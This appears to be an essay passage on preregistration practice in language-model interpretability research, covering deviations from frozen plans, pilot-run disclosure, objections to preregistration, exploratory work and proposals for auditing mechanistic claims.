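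*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) distinguishes preregistered choices from later ones. The researchers locked their plan on 20 July, before they extracted data from five new models or model versions. On 25 July, after taking the measurements but before grading any comparison, they fixed further details, such as how to group the results when correcting for multiple tests. They don't count those details as preregistered. A table lists each directional prediction with its outcome, and a fuller released version gives the status of every registered item.

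Xu and Chen registered their fourth study, on the prompts and code that surround a language model, with OSF. But they failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication run, so they downgraded every result in that study from confirmatory to descriptive. Although the slip may well have had no effect on the results, treating it as serious makes their other confirmatory labels easier to believe.

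Some deviations from a preregistered plan are failures to carry it out. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat carries over to a model that acts as an agent with tools. The plan required steering to beat random directions before a model could enter the analysis, but that check was never run. Applying it afterwards removed one case, which the main finding did not rely on. Pinto also audited the plan and found registered outcomes that no code in the project could have produced. A trial run on data not used for the reported results can catch such faults. Modgil did this in the first fluid study by running the final configuration on training and validation data before opening the test set.

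### When the frozen setting is a poor one

A researcher can follow a preregistration procedure perfectly and still freeze the wrong layer. Agarwal and colleagues report in their appendix on preregistration that they froze layers 55 and 58 for Gemma, but layers 58 and 60 turned out to have the strongest effect in the held-out data. They scored the frozen layers anyway, and they attribute Gemma's four near misses to this.

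The paper's main text and steering appendix, however, both give 58 and 60 as the frozen layers. Gemma's one confirmed prediction rests on 18 changed signs, the same total the appendix reports for layers 58 and 60. The confirmation may therefore come from a layer that the frozen document didn't name. The commit history is public, so someone could settle this by looking at the original file.

A poor setting makes a failed prediction ambiguous, because the claim may be false or may be true at a layer that nobody tested. *Before the Choice* had the same problem with its failed probe. The activations might not contain the information, or the probe might be unable to read it. The researchers ran a follow-up to tell these explanations apart and were careful not to call it a second attempt at the original test.

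Preregistering a poorly chosen setting does limited harm to a claim that an effect exists, because the researcher can explore again and test a new layer on fresh data. The risk is greater when the claim is that an effect is absent, because a researcher who preregisters a single weak coefficient is almost certain to find no effect, even if a stronger coefficient would produce one.

### A template that includes pilot runs

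A researcher could also try 110 settings on the held-out data, pick the winner, and then "preregister" it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, by Vaccaro, proposes a template designed partly to prevent this. It asks researchers to record:

- the exact version of each model, and for open models the exact weights file;
- every prompt, word for word, along with the sampling settings and the rules for retries;
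- the history of pilot runs, including how many prompts and which models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses;
- which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory;
- the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, and what to do with refused or malformed answers;
- every variation that they will use to check robustness, with a commitment to report all of them.

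Researchers who preregister must attest that data collection hasn't begun. If a later stage depends on the results of an earlier one, the plan has to state the rule for choosing what to do next. Vaccaro's example is to add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%.

Most existing preregistrations lack a pilot history. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is normal and acceptable, but a reader who knows about the other fourteen will understand that the registered prompt may be the one where the effect is strongest, and that a successful test shows little about the rest. Zhu discloses in the record that six of the predictions came after two pilot runs of a 1,296-run experiment.

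Vaccaro designed the preregistration template for experiments that treat language models like participants in a psychology study. For steering or probing, it would need extra fields for the layers, coefficients, token position and coherence filter, including the values tried for each during discovery.

Vaccaro cites studies finding that preregistered research in human psychology reported smaller effects and more null results than other research. This could be because preregistration limits selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

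### Objections

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense when experiments are expensive, but has little point when each costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because cost used to limit how many versions anyone could try. Literature reviews are a precedent, since reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing and registering such reviews in advance is now widely accepted. Horton and colleagues do have a point about the remedy, though, because if each run is that cheap, publishing the whole sweep is cheap too. For a claim about how an effect varies with layer or coefficient, the full sweep would be more informative than results from one setting fixed in advance.

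A related objection is that open code is already a good safeguard in machine learning, since anyone can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro answers that the released code reproduces only the final version, not the ones the researchers abandoned. It also leaves reviewers to search for alternatives, even though they have little time and the original team already knows what it tried.

Vaccaro doesn't deny that preregistration can be gamed, since a dishonest researcher can lie about pilot runs. Vaccaro replies that a detailed record makes lying riskier, particularly when the researcher also has to release raw outputs. This seems fair, but most of the problems in earlier sections can arise without dishonesty. A preregistration that specifies layer 12 will correct a researcher who sincerely believes that layer 14 was the obvious choice all along.

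The objection that any one frozen setting is arbitrary is harder to answer. Pinto, for example, divided the effect of steering in agents by its effect in chat. In all five cases that could be scored, the ratio was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108. Two honest researchers who preregistered different strengths could therefore confirm opposite claims about the same model. Vaccaro accepts that one specification can't support a general claim, and suggests preregistering the whole set of specifications and a rule for combining them, such as a specification curve or the worst case.

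Preregistration needn't favour significance tests over estimation and prediction, because a researcher can just as well fix in advance the quantity to estimate or the data to predict. Modgil's pass marks, for example, were mostly effect sizes and counts of successes. Vaccaro also considers the complaint that preregistration favours significance tests.

### Exploration in a young field

The remaining objection is that preregistration hampers discovery. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label it as exploration. In *Not One Belief* (2026), both hypotheses of a preregistered pilot failed. One was that a model's stated confidence would rise when a user tried to mislead it, but it fell by 0.17. While examining the failures, the researchers noticed that their measures were responding to different parts of the user's message, and the rest of the paper builds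 on that observation. They label all of it exploratory except two later studies that they preregistered separately.

Labelling work "exploratory" may not be enough if readers and reviewers treat exploratory work as second best. *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a 2024 essay by Olah and Jermyn at Anthropic, argues against that attitude. They say that testing hypotheses against each other is useful once a field knows which ones to consider, and that interpretability researchers don't know this. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion, so even careful tests of the listed sources would not have identified the right one.

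They also warn against measuring the wrong thing rigorously. A paper may define a metric, claim that it tracks some property, and then measure it with error bars, when the claim itself is the weak point. In an example from their own team, summary statistics made a change to dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs) look promising, until someone examined the features and saw that the statistics were misleading. Preregistration doesn't help here. Richards fixed every detail of how to measure holonomy in advance, but what the measurement tracks is still an open question.

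Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure" instead of statistical significance. This is a pattern so intricate that neither noise nor the instrument could have produced it. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. The cells would be real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them.

This is a good argument for claims that something exists, where searching is legitimate anyway. It doesn't extend to claims about the size of an effect or which of two methods is better, because a score of 0.68 has no intricate structure to serve as evidence. Striking structure can also mislead. Olah and Jermyn mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. Some look richly structured only because they copy the structure of the image. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that it is very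 easy to fool oneself with qualitative work, so a preregistered test is a natural next step once exploration has produced something definite enough to predict.

### Proposals for testing and auditing claims

Two proposals from 2026 try to turn this into common practice. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, sets out three stages for a claim about how a network works:

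1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the claimed mechanism, preregister it, and test it on networks that played no part in forming the claim.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism directly, at several strengths and with controls, and report the size of the effect.
3. **Validate.** Test whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning any hyperparameters.

The last stage goes beyond most of the studies above. Agarwal and colleagues used new problems but the same models, and chose new layers for each model. Bugaud's rule would show whether a finding holds without a new search for settings each time.

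Bugaud tried the procedure on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to test a claim about dimensions of the network's state that don't respond to the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction reached an AUROC of 0.97, and 97.8% of the cases it flagged at the preregistered threshold were correct. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Bugaud reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, so readers know how many were tested.

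Doing the same with large language models would be hard, because nobody can train 300 of them to test one claim, and the available ones share much of their design and data. The second and third stages are more practical, and a researcher could at least test each new model at a relative depth and strength fixed using earlier ones.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after publication. It begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Preregistration wouldn't have prevented this, since each team could have fixed its method in advance and still reached the same conclusion as before.

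One proposal is a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections that don't amount to a paper. Useful practices would gradually become guidelines, and a separate system would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone found that a steering result held at only one layer, for example, readers could see which later claims relied on it.

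Lan and colleagues agree with Olah and Jermyn that a free-form start suited the field, but think the field now has enough experience to begin setting standards. They want these to be minimal and open to revision, partly because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. The main doubt about the platform is that it would need many people to contribute work that earns little credit. But it could collect the settings that other people tried and found didn't work, which no single team's preregistration contains.
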